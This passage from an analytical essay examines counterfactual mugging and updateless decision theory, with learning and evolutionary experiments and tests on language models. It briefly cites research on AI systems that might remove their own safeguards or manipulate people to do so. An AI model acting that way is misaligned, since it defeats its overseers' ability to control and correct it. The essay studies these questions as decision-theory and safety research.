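Fallenstein first concluded that you shouldn't pay in a more extreme version of the problem, in which Omega tossed its coin a million years ago and would have turned the sky green on heads. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody ever had a reason to become someone who pays in this game. By 2014, Fallenstein had changed position. In a green-sky world, the person who grows up under a blue sky would be merely possible, yet Omega would still act on what that person would do if asked. If that possible person reasoned "I exist, so the sky was always going to be blue" and refused, Omega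 would withhold the reward from the people who really lived there. You reason in the same way as the possible person, so Fallenstein concluded that you should pay.

This argument covers muggings that you could not have prepared for by self-modification. But it relies on giving weight to a world you have always known to be unreal, and refusers reject doing so. Since self-modification no longer supports UDT in these cases, UDT needs an independent defence.

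### Can the maker trust its successor?

Building a successor that pays works only if the successor remains disposed to pay. Demski studies a general form of this problem in *Understanding Trust*. A set of properties *tiles* if, roughly, an agent that has them will preserve them when it modifies itself or creates other agents. Demski is concerned with AI systems that might be motivated to remove their safeguards, directly or by manipulating people. The paper sketches basic results for expected-utility maximisers that use several versions of UDT.

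Counterfactual mugging is a small test of this property. Suppose the successor has a rule to pay Omega but uses CDT for everything else, including decisions about its own code. When it learns that the coin landed tails, it deletes the rule, because doing so saves $100 and no longer affects the prediction. An accurate Omega would foresee this, so the maker would gain nothing by adding the rule. To secure the $10,000 on heads, the maker has to ensure that the successor also follows the policy that was best before the toss when it decides whether to change its own code.

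The maker may also introduce an error. If the rewrite has a probability *d* of causing a loss of *L* dollars, it is worthwhile only if the expected gain from becoming a payer exceeds *d* × *L*. Suppose the chance of meeting a suitable Omega is one in a thousand, so the expected gain is $4.95. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 billion error has an expected cost of $1,000. A capable agent could therefore see every advantage of paying and still sensibly leave its own code alone. A simple contract would avoid this risk, but it might not cover the game that arises.

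### The cost of committing too early

The timeline gives a CDT agent a reason to commit as soon as possible, because Son-of-CDT will ignore any prediction that the commitment comes too late to influence. But an agent that commits early may not know which predictors exist, what they reward, or what better options it will discover later.

A commitment you can't revise can be expensive. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of meeting No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused Omega, and a 70% chance of playing Omega's game. Paying is worth 0.7 × $4,950 = $3,465 and refusing is worth 0.3 × $10,000 = $3,000, so you bind yourself to paying. You then learn that the chance of meeting No-mega is really 60%. Paying is now worth $1,980 and refusing $6,000, so being unable to revise the commitment costs you $4,020 on average.

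You could avoid that loss by committing to a conditional rule, such as paying only if No-mega's probability, given your evidence, is below about 33%. Like one of Meacham's strategies, a commitment can prescribe different acts depending on what you have learned. But it has to specify which discoveries may change what you do, and you may not have thought of the one that turns out to matter.

One LessWrong commenter pictured an agent as a group of parts that vote on what to do. A commitment is a part that keeps its vote but no longer learns. How much a commitment harms the agent depends on how often that part votes for something stupid and on the resources needed to store it. The commenter expected storage to take relatively few resources for agents that become much smarter over time, but thought early commitments could be harmful because the agent makes them before it can work out better alternatives.

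Other agents can add to the pressure to commit early. In the LessWrong discussion about blackmail, a baron threatens to reveal a countess's secret unless she pays him. One participant argued that whoever commits first wins, because once the baron has bound himself to carry out the threat, the countess gains nothing by resolving not to pay. Another replied that she should act as though she had already committed to not paying, since a baron who could read her code would then see no point in threatening her. If both sides accept the first argument, each has a reason to commit before learning much about the other.

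Omega doesn't compete with you in this way, so the only reason to hurry in counterfactual mugging is that you must act before Omega makes its prediction. Your policy can still depend on what you later learn about No-mega, Omega's honesty and the amounts at stake. But if it also lets you change your mind when the coin lands tails, you will keep the $100, and an accurate Omega will have predicted that.

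## Choosing how much knowledge the agent should set aside

An agent that pays Omega sets aside only how the coin landed and still relies on its other knowledge, including that Omega is honest and that the coin was fair. Under UDT, the agent ranks its policies using its beliefs from some earlier point, and the policy it chooses depends on which point it uses.

Call the chosen state the agent's *standpoint*, and let *t* be the probability of tails from that standpoint. Paying costs $100 with probability *t* and brings $10,000 with probability 1 − *t*, so it is the better policy when

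10,000(1 − *t*) > 100*t*,

which means when *t* is below about 0.990. For a payment *c* and a prize *R*, the threshold is *R*/(*R* + *c*). Demski uses a $10 payment and a $100 prize, which gives 10/11, or about 0.909.

Before a fair toss, *t* is 0.5 and paying is easily the better policy. But if the agent's prior already includes the result, *t* is 1 and the best policy is to refuse, even under UDT. Demski accepted this in his exchange with Leong and said that only a maker who already knew the result would want to create such an agent.

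### From a coin toss to a digit of pi

Suppose first that Omega tosses a quantum coin and that nothing earlier determines the result. Even someone who knew everything about the world before the toss would give tails a probability of 0.5, so paying is the better policy from every earlier standpoint.

Nesov's coin is deterministic, so it is fair only to someone who doesn't know details such as the exact force of the toss. If you took those details into account, *t* could be close to 1 before the coin left Omega's hand. So you have to set aside both the result and anything that would have let you predict it. You don't know such details when you meet Omega, so you should still pay if you accept UDT.

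The choice is harder when your uncertainty has changed over time. Suppose somebody put a ball in an urn long ago. If it is blue, Omega asks you for $1,000. If it is red, Omega gives you $1,000, provided you would have paid on blue. With equal stakes, paying is better only if your probability for blue is below one half. Last month you put it at 40%, and yesterday, after reading a report about the urn, you put it at 60%. Omega now shows you a blue ball. You should pay if you use last month's probability and refuse if you use yesterday's, and UDT doesn't specify which to use. At Nesov's stakes you would pay on either estimate, since both are far below the roughly 99% at which paying stops being better.

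You may also have trouble recovering your earlier estimate. People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, so once you have seen the blue ball, you may overestimate how likely blue seemed before.

| What decides whether Omega asks | Standpoints that leave the answer open |
|---|---|
| Quantum coin | Any before the toss |
| Deterministic coin | Any without the physical details that fix the result |
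| Ball already in an urn | Any before you had strong evidence about the ball |
| Digit of pi | Any before you worked out the digit |

### Evidence that the predictor uses too

An agent that sets the toss aside can still learn about the coin. In a variant from Demski, the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets you watch practice tosses before the one that counts. If all *n* practice tosses land tails, the probability that the next one will too is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). At Nesov's stakes, this probability passes the threshold after 100 tails in a row.

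Whether you should then refuse depends on what Omega predicts. Suppose that, if the final toss lands heads, Omega predicts what you would have done on tails after the same practice tosses. Then the best policy is to use the evidence and refuse to pay after 100 straight tails.

Alternatively, Omega might consider every series of practice tosses you could have seen and, if the coin lands heads, give you the prize with a probability equal to your overall chance of paying. Being disposed to refuse after 100 straight tails then slightly lowers your chance of getting the $10,000 even when the practice tosses go differently. Being disposed to pay after any given series is worth at least $4,900 (0.5 × $10,000 − $100) multiplied by the prior probability of that series. So you should pay no matter which tosses you have seen.

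Demski concludes that a UDT agent acts on information exactly when Omega's reasoning takes it into account. In such cases the best policy already determines how much evidence to ignore, so the agent doesn't have to choose. It still needs a sensible prior about the coin's bias to work out that policy.

### When the other branch is impossible

Omega could use the 10,000th decimal digit of pi instead of a coin toss. It tells you that the digit is 8 and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit. Before calculating the digit, you might think odd and even equally likely, which would make paying worth $4,950, as with the coin.

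However, it is unclear what Omega is supposed to predict. If Omega used the next digit, which is 5, it would have to work out whether you would have paid if the digit had been even. But if you always check the digit before deciding, you would find that it is odd. For this reason, a commenter on the 2012 LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* thought the game wasn't well defined.

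Omega could instead predict what you would do if somebody told you the digit was even and you didn't check. Or it could edit a copy of your program so that the step that calculates whether the digit is odd or even always returns "even". This is easy enough if the program has one such step. It is much harder to say what you would do if 1 were even, because much of your other reasoning depends on 1 being odd.

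Another commenter suggested comparing the lengths of proofs, since a false premise lets you prove both that the agent pays and that it refuses. If the proof from "the digit is even" to "the agent pays" is much shorter than the proof to "the agent refuses", Omega should predict payment. But some digits might have such short proofs of being odd that the agent couldn't arrange for a shorter proof that it pays, and a third participant asked why the agent should lose money for that.

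Omega could avoid the problem by choosing at random which digit to use. Some digits really are even, so it could predict what you would do if it showed you one of those. The game would then be much like an ordinary coin toss.

### How much thinking to disregard

Even with the prediction defined, an agent has to decide how much of its own thinking to disregard. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't yet calculate the digit and has to write a program that will face Omega later. The program will have plenty of computing power, and the AI will get its winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay. Paying amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, which is worth taking if the two are equally likely.

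So the AI writes a program that pays, even though the program may find the digit as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4. To decide this without special instructions, the program seems to need a permanent *logical prior*, a set of probabilities for mathematical claims that it keeps using after it knows which claims are true.

The post was a response to Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. In Dai's problem, you want as many paperclips as possible, and another agent wants as many staples as possible. Omega has calculated the millionth digit of pi. If the digit had been even, Omega would have made a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and put the other agent in charge. But the digit was odd, so Omega made one that could produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples, and put you in charge. You check the digit and also find that it is odd.

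The other agent now asks you to hand over the universe. Before either of you knew the digit, you would have agreed that whoever got control should hand it to the other, because that would have given you a 50% chance of 10²⁰ paperclips instead of a 50% chance of 10¹⁰. If you accept this argument, Dai asks, "how far are we supposed to push this?" You might also have to honour deals you would have made before you knew that 1 + 1 = 2.

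One participant at first thought you should keep the universe, because both agents know the digit and the other agent has nothing left to offer. Someone then asked whether, before calculating the digit, you should turn yourself into an agent that would hand the universe over. The first participant changed position more than once and ended up unsure how to decide in such problems.

Dai also considered two people building an AI together who have to agree on its goals. They could decide now how much weight to give each person's goals, or let the AI work out a bargain once it knows more about what it can achieve. They might even have to bargain as though they knew less than they do.

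*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, from a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research group, proposes a compromise. An agent should pay when Omega uses a digit of pi for counterfactual mugging, but should calculate the digit before accepting a straightforward bet on it. To do this, the agent chooses which program to run rather than choosing an answer directly. It compares programs using several mathematical theories, which may include one where the digit is odd and one where it is even. At least one of these must be inconsistent, but the agent gives shorter proofs more weight, so it can still draw useful conclusions from an inconsistent theory if the contradiction takes a long proof to reach.

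A program that calculates the digit first does well in the straightforward bet under both theories. In the mugging, a program that pays loses $100 under one theory and gains $10,000 under the other. The method gives the desired answer to both problems, but only with a suitable prior, and someone still has to decide which theories to include and how much weight to give each.

### What it costs to go back too far

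The further back the agent goes, the less its earlier beliefs may be worth using. Demski considers agents that use *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them as the agent thinks. Early on, these probabilities can be "almost anything". If such an agent started with a 99.5% probability that the digit was even, it would refuse to pay for no good reason. It could make much worse mistakes in problems with higher stakes.

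A strange possibility in the prior can also affect the agent's behaviour permanently. In *In defense of open minded UDT*, Demski imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward agents for having an updateful policy. Suppose an agent gives Lizard World a prior probability of *L* and expects a reward of *V* dollars there for refusing muggings on Earth. If it will otherwise face Omega on Earth, it refuses when

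*L* × *V* > (1 − *L*) × $4,950.

If *L* is one in a thousand, a reward above about $4.95 million is enough to make a UDT agent refuse to pay. It keeps turning down good deals because of Lizard World even after it is sure that it lives on Earth, when an updateful agent would stop considering Lizard World.

A commenter replied that any agent can have this problem. Someone might avoid apples for life because of a strong prior belief that a god would reward this after death. The commenter's remedy in both cases was a reasonable prior. Demski thought that UDT had the problem "significantly worse". Another commenter pointed out that there might be as many anti-lizards, who punish what the lizards reward. Demski admitted overstating the case but doubted that everything would cancel out.

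A prior that favours simple worlds would help with No-mega, the being that rewards people who would have refused Omega. In a common version of this prior, each extra bit needed to describe a world halves its probability. No-mega's description has to include Omega's game, so it should be longer than Omega's. Paying is better when Omega is a little more than twice as likely as No-mega, so two extra bits would be enough. But a complicated world can still outweigh simpler ones if its reward is large enough.

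Sometimes an updateless agent doesn't act on what it learns about its own goals. In another example from the same discussion, an agent doesn't know whether puppies or rainbows are valuable, and it will find out before acting. It can make either rainbows, which are worth 100 if rainbows are valuable, or puppies, which are worth 90 if puppies are. If only what happens in the agent's own world matters, making whichever turns out to be valuable is worth 95 on average, while always making rainbows is worth 50.

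But suppose each possible set of values also covers what the agent would have made in the other world. Always making rainbows is now worth 200 if rainbows are valuable and 0 if puppies are, for an average of 100. Following the evidence is still worth 95. The UDT agent therefore makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter.

The disadvantages can be greater when several agents reason this way. Suppose two drivers head towards each other, and each can commit to driving straight. A driver who commits gains 10 if the other swerves and loses 90 if neither does, while swerving is worth 0. Committing looks better to a driver who thinks the other is more than 90% likely to swerve. If both start out 95% confident that the other will swerve, and commit without thinking further, they crash.

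Waiting to see what the other driver does would avoid the crash, but if they know you will wait, they have a reason to go straight. Even thinking about what they will do can put you at a disadvantage, because you may conclude that they are going to commit and then feel forced to swerve. Each driver then has a reason to commit early, as the baron and the countess do.

An updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted. But that response may be a bad one if the earlier self knew little about the other driver. If the agent instead uses what it now knows to choose its response, it has updated, and the other driver can exploit it again.

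### Setting aside less

An agent could ignore what it has observed when ranking its policies but use everything it can calculate. It would then pay when Omega tosses a coin but refuse when Omega uses the 10,000th digit of pi, unless Omega had picked that digit at random. It wouldn't have to honour bargains based on false arithmetic, but before calculating a digit, it would sometimes want to build a successor that would pay on that digit.

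Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish between being uncertain about a possibility and never having thought of it. In their proposal, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility revises its prior to include it. The agent then follows the policy that is best under the revised prior, even if it had committed to a different one.

Suppose the agent had never imagined anything like Omega. When Omega appears, the agent asks what probabilities it should have had at the start if it had thought of such games. It should still have given tails a 50% chance, so it pays. Suppose it later thinks of No-mega for the first time and decides it should have given No-mega a 40% chance and Omega 60%. It then switches to refusing, because 40% is above the threshold of about 33%.

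A commenter under the LessWrong version, *Open minded updatelessness*, objected that an agent gives up value if it can revoke a commitment. The reply was that the agent loses no expected value in the relevant sense, because it does what would have been best according to the prior it now thinks it should have had. This is a good answer if the agent can revise its prior without using what it has since observed. But an agent that first thinks of a possibility after seeing tails has to work out what it would have believed beforehand, and hindsight could distort that judgment. Other agents might also deliberately draw its attention to possibilities that make it give in.

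The rule Demski calls *Eventual Learning* lets the agent set information aside only temporarily. At each time, the agent uses UDT with a prior that includes its observations up to some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. For example, in week 20 it might use its beliefs from week 10, and in week 40 its beliefs from week 20.

Suppose Omega tosses a coin in week 10, it lands tails, and Omega returns every week to play again using the same toss. A standard UDT agent pays each time, for a total of about $260,000 over 50 years. It would have received about $26 million if the coin had landed heads. An agent using Eventual Learning stops paying around week 20, when its prior begins to include the toss. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the same agent would keep paying, because its prior would never include the latest result.

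Demski doesn't claim that rational agents must follow Eventual Learning. Before the toss, an agent that follows it would rather become one that never stops paying, so it has a reason to modify itself. A commenter under *In defense of open minded UDT* argued that an agent that updates on a particular piece of information can lose the benefit of coordinating with its other possible selves, while one that doesn't update can be "entrenched forever". Demski replied that an agent that faces many such problems can update in some and not in others.

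### Updating on everything

Someone might conclude that the agent should update on everything it learns. It would then refuse to pay Omega on tails, unless it thought it might be a simulation. But it would stop considering Lizard World and would act on its best information about other agents.

*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* supports part of this case by using UDT to argue that consistency, as a standard for rational agents, can conflict with learning when taken to extremes. An agent that sticks to its first beliefs is consistent over time, but it does very badly if those beliefs were poor.

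However, these drawbacks come from poor priors, strange possibilities and opponents who exploit what the agent does. In Nesov's case, everyone knows that the coin is fair, and Omega is genuine by stipulation, so the general advantages of updating give you little reason to refuse to pay. To justify refusing, you still need something like Guaranteed Payoffs, the principle that you should take the better option once you are certain what each would bring.

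### Whether anything determines the standpoint

Demski shows that letting an agent modify itself won't eliminate all but one standpoint if the agent uses the version of UDT that chooses a whole policy at once. If payoffs depend only on its outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because for any policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same outward behaviour without it. This holds for any prior, so an agent that starts with *t* at 0.5 sees no advantage in becoming a refuser, and one that starts with *t* at 1 sees none in becoming a payer.

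Meacham's rule picks out the agent's initial credences, but it is hard to say what a person's initial credences were, and a reasoning program's may be arbitrary. You could use the beliefs the agent had when it was built or when it became updateless, but then its choice depends on what its maker happened to know at the time. Demski's *In defense of open minded UDT* suggests that we are looking for the prior we would endorse on reflection. One commenter similarly thought finding the right prior was a job for philosophy. Another doubted that any general rule could separate safe updates from harmful ones, and thought it better to study the situations that agents are likely to face.

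The choice of what knowledge to set aside makes little difference for Nesov's coin. If you leave out the result and anything that would have revealed it, *t* is about 0.5, far below the threshold of 0.990. But the choice can decide the answer when Omega uses a digit of pi. Demski thought it sensible to refuse if Omega used the first digit, which almost everyone knows, and was willing to let agents differ over the fifth. None of these proposals gives a principled point at which an agent should start paying, so the choice remains partly free for logical coins.

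## Checking the prediction against agents that learn or evolve

Demski's claim that highly capable agents will pay is partly a prediction, so we can check it against what agents do after they have learned from experience, or after selection has removed those that did badly. In his exchange with Leong, Demski allowed that a learner may refuse a finite number of muggings, but he didn't think it should keep refusing forever.

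A few refusals cost little in the long run. If Omega plays 1,000 rounds with a new coin each time, an agent that refuses in the first ten and pays in the rest can expect to average about $4,900 a round, against $4,950 for one that always pays.

Demski thought we can conclude little from a truly one-shot case. An agent that has had no chance to learn might do anything, and he was willing to call any choice reasonable, including refusing to pay. He argued that even in a one-off game, something must have convinced the agent that it was dealing with Omega, and a designer or evolution must have shaped how it reasons.

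Leong replied that you can learn about a situation without having faced it. You might watch other agents meet Omega, or hear about the game from someone who has proved trustworthy. Demski agreed, but expected such an agent to generalise from similar situations, and so to act much as if it had played before. Leong answered that we can study repeated games to understand learning without turning every problem into a repeated game.

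Leong is right that an agent can know the rules of a game it has never played. But what it learns to do depends on whether the reports it learns from cover the whole game or only the agents who saw tails. An agent that learns from its own rewards has the same problem.

### What a learner gives credit for

Suppose Omega plays every week with a new coin and always knows the agent's current policy. Over ten weeks with five heads and five tails, an agent that always pays loses $500 and receives $50,000, for an average net gain of $4,950 a week. An agent that always refuses gets nothing.

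A learner that records the reward immediately following each act records −$100 whenever it pays and $0 whenever it refuses. When the coin lands heads, it receives $10,000 without having done anything, so it doesn't attribute the money to paying. It soon learns to refuse, and the prizes stop. If it still pays 5% of the time to keep exploring, and Omega awards the prize on 5% of heads, it averages $247.50 a week.

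Another learner might follow one policy for ten weeks, then the other for ten weeks, and compare the totals. It will conclude that refusing is better only if all ten tosses land tails while it follows the policy of paying, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

A cruder Omega might assume that the agent will do whatever it did the last time it was asked. Paying today then causes Omega to award a prize each time the coin lands heads before the next request, an average of one prize. A learner that counts these later rewards gains $9,900 on average by paying, and a CDT agent would pay too. Both would be paying for the ordinary benefits of reputation, which Nesov's one-off game rules out.

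| What the learner compares | Paying | Refusing | What it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward right after each act | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| The weekly average under each policy | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| Rewards up to the next request, if Omega goes by the last answer | $9,900 | $0 | Pay |

The learner that compares policies pays because it collects the prizes itself in other weeks. It might keep paying in a game that it knows will happen only once, but its past rewards aren't evidence that it should.

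### Reinforcement learning

No published experiment seems to have tested agents that learn or evolve on counterfactual mugging. The closest evidence comes mostly from Newcomb's problem, where the agent that makes the choice also receives the reward.

In reinforcement learning, a program adjusts its behaviour in response to rewards. Many of these programs estimate the value of each act in each situation, much like the learner that ends up refusing. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens to such programs when rewards also depend directly on the agent's policy.

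They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses each day, at random, between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way, and careful driving looks clearly better. But if every such car drives carefully and everyone knows it, other drivers start cutting in. Comparing the two styles day by day misses this drawback, because it shows only what each style achieves while other drivers' expectations stay the same.

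Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy while continuing to try every act, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that each act the agent takes is the best available given that it has that policy. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5. The agent takes only the opaque box with probability *p*, and that box contains 10 with the same probability. The agent's average reward is 5 + 5*p*, so it would do best by always taking one box. Yet for any fixed *p*, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. The only ratifiable policy is therefore always to take both, which earns 5 instead of 10.

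A learner that stops exploring can avoid this result, since it may settle on one box and never discover that taking both would pay more. The result also depends on what the predictor foresees. If it predicts the act itself with fixed accuracy, Bell and colleagues note, the learner faces an ordinary problem, because taking one box is regularly followed by the larger reward. This may be why *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that standard learners found the choice with the highest expected utility in Newcomb's problem.

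Neither study tested counterfactual mugging, but the reasoning about ratifiable policies applies to it. Whatever the agent's policy is, refusing on tails is worth $100 more than paying, so the only ratifiable policy is to refuse. A predictor that foresees the act itself doesn't help here. The agent never collects a prize in a round where it pays, so a learner that values single acts can't connect paying with the prize.

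Learners that assign values to whole policies don't have this problem. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which such learners learn to choose the policy with the highest expected utility. They also mention newer methods that estimate a policy's value directly, but were unsure how practical these would be. So whether a trained agent would pay depends on how its training assigns credit. A program could become very capable at ordinary tasks through a method that would train it to refuse Omega.

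### An agent that evaluates policies

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that evaluates whole policies. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a framework for agents that can't assign a single probability to everything. Such an agent keeps a set of candidate probability distributions and chooses the policy whose worst-case expected value is highest.

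They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. The predictor could read the agent's policy, and its accuracy *α* ranged from 0.5, which is guessing, to 1. Taking one box is worth 10*α* dollars on average and taking both is worth 11 − 10*α*, so taking one is better when *α* is above 0.55. In results averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes below that point and one box above it.

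This shows that a working program can choose well when a predictor reads its policy, but not that it can learn to do so. The researchers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at the start, and note that it had nothing left to learn.

The agent's treatment of ruled-out branches bears more directly on counterfactual mugging. When this agent observes something, it adds the value of the branches it has ruled out to a running total called an offset. Suppose it met Omega, saw tails and calculated a separate offset for each policy. For paying, the tails branch would contribute 0.5 × (−$100) and the offset would be 0.5 × $10,000, for a total of $4,950. For refusing, both would be zero. By this calculation, the agent should pay. Aryal and colleagues didn't test this case, and their Newcomb experiment didn't use the offset, because the agent observes nothing relevant before it chooses.

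### Selection among fixed types

Under evolution, an agent that does well passes on its whole way of deciding, so nothing has to identify which act earned the reward. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) simulated competition between FDT and CDT agents. In each generation, agents that had earned more were more likely to be copied, and those that had earned less were more likely to be removed. Agents kept their theory, except for a few that switched at random each generation.

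One simulation used the transparent Newcomb problem, with 3,000 agents split evenly between FDT and CDT, 100 rounds per generation and a predictor with 99% accuracy. The large prize was 10,000 and the small one 1,000, so an FDT agent expects 9,910 per round and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT took over within 100 generations. When all the agents started with CDT, FDT had also taken over by generation 200.

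Topper then randomly chose the prizes and an accuracy between 0.5 and 1. FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 0.689. When taking one box isn't worthwhile, an FDT agent takes both, so it earns the same as a CDT agent and selection favors neither.

FDT also spread in a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which each player received a signal of the other's type. When the signal was right 90% of the time, FDT agents cooperated if it indicated another FDT agent and otherwise defected. In the first generation, their expected score was 6.8 points a round, against 6.1 for agents that always defected and 3.1 for agents that always cooperated. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defected and had no advantage.

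Topper didn't simulate counterfactual mugging, in which someone who pays on tails gets nothing back.

Selection should still favour payers if the game is common. Over 100 rounds, a payer would average $495,000 and a refuser would get nothing. Even if each agent played only once, with its own toss, half the payers would win $10,000. As long as richer agents left more descendants, paying would spread through the winners. But if a single toss for the whole population landed tails and Omega never returned, payers would only have lost money, and selection would favour refusers.

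### Why losing doesn't teach a CDT agent

A CDT agent that keeps losing to predictors doesn't learn to avoid the losses. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a bet that shows why. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the agent may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted the agent wouldn't buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

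Whichever box you buy has only a 25% chance of containing the $3, so you lose 25 cents on average. A CDT agent buys one anyway. It treats the contents as fixed, and it knows that at least one box contains $3 because the seller can't have predicted that it would buy both. It must therefore give one of the boxes at least a 50% chance of containing the money, so it values that box at $1.50 or more.

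Suppose the agent has played many times and noticed that it usually buys the first box. It infers that the seller has probably predicted this again and put the money in the second box, so it buys the second. If that becomes a habit she can predict, the first box starts to look better. The agent keeps losing as long as she predicts accurately, even though it keeps learning about her.

The agent can even foresee the loss. In an extended version, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. The agent treats its choice on Tuesday like any other event it can forecast. It expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents, so it pays the 20 cents. It could have kept all its money by refusing both offers.

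A CDT agent can learn how often a predictor of its behaviour is right, just as an outside observer can. But unless it modifies itself, it can't use this when comparing its options, because CDT holds the prediction fixed while the act varies, whatever the predictor's track record.

A defender of CDT could suggest choosing a box by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to simply choosing a box. They add that a seller who can see the agent toss a coin could empty both boxes.

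The bet is an argument against CDT, but it doesn't test whether an agent would pay in counterfactual mugging. An EDT agent declines both boxes and still refuses to pay Omega after seeing tails.

### What language models have been asked

Language models could easily be asked about Omega, but the published tests concentrate on other problems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test called counterfactual mugging, in which the tester would tell a model that training will select only models that answer a certain question in a way that scores badly on some goal, then see how the model answers. Like Nesov's case, this test involves a sacrifice, but it has no coin toss and no branch that the model already knows to be unreal. A model might make the sacrifice simply because it expects to be selected for doing so.

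DTBench is probably the largest set of questions on these topics, with 537 multiple-choice items, most of them by Caspar Oesterheld. Epoch AI describes it as covering Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents do, but doesn't mention counterfactual mugging. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, found that most of the nine models they tested cooperated more in a prisoner's dilemma when told that the other player was similar to them. A model can cooperate for its own benefit in the game it is playing, so its choice there is little evidence of whether it would pay Omega after seeing tails.
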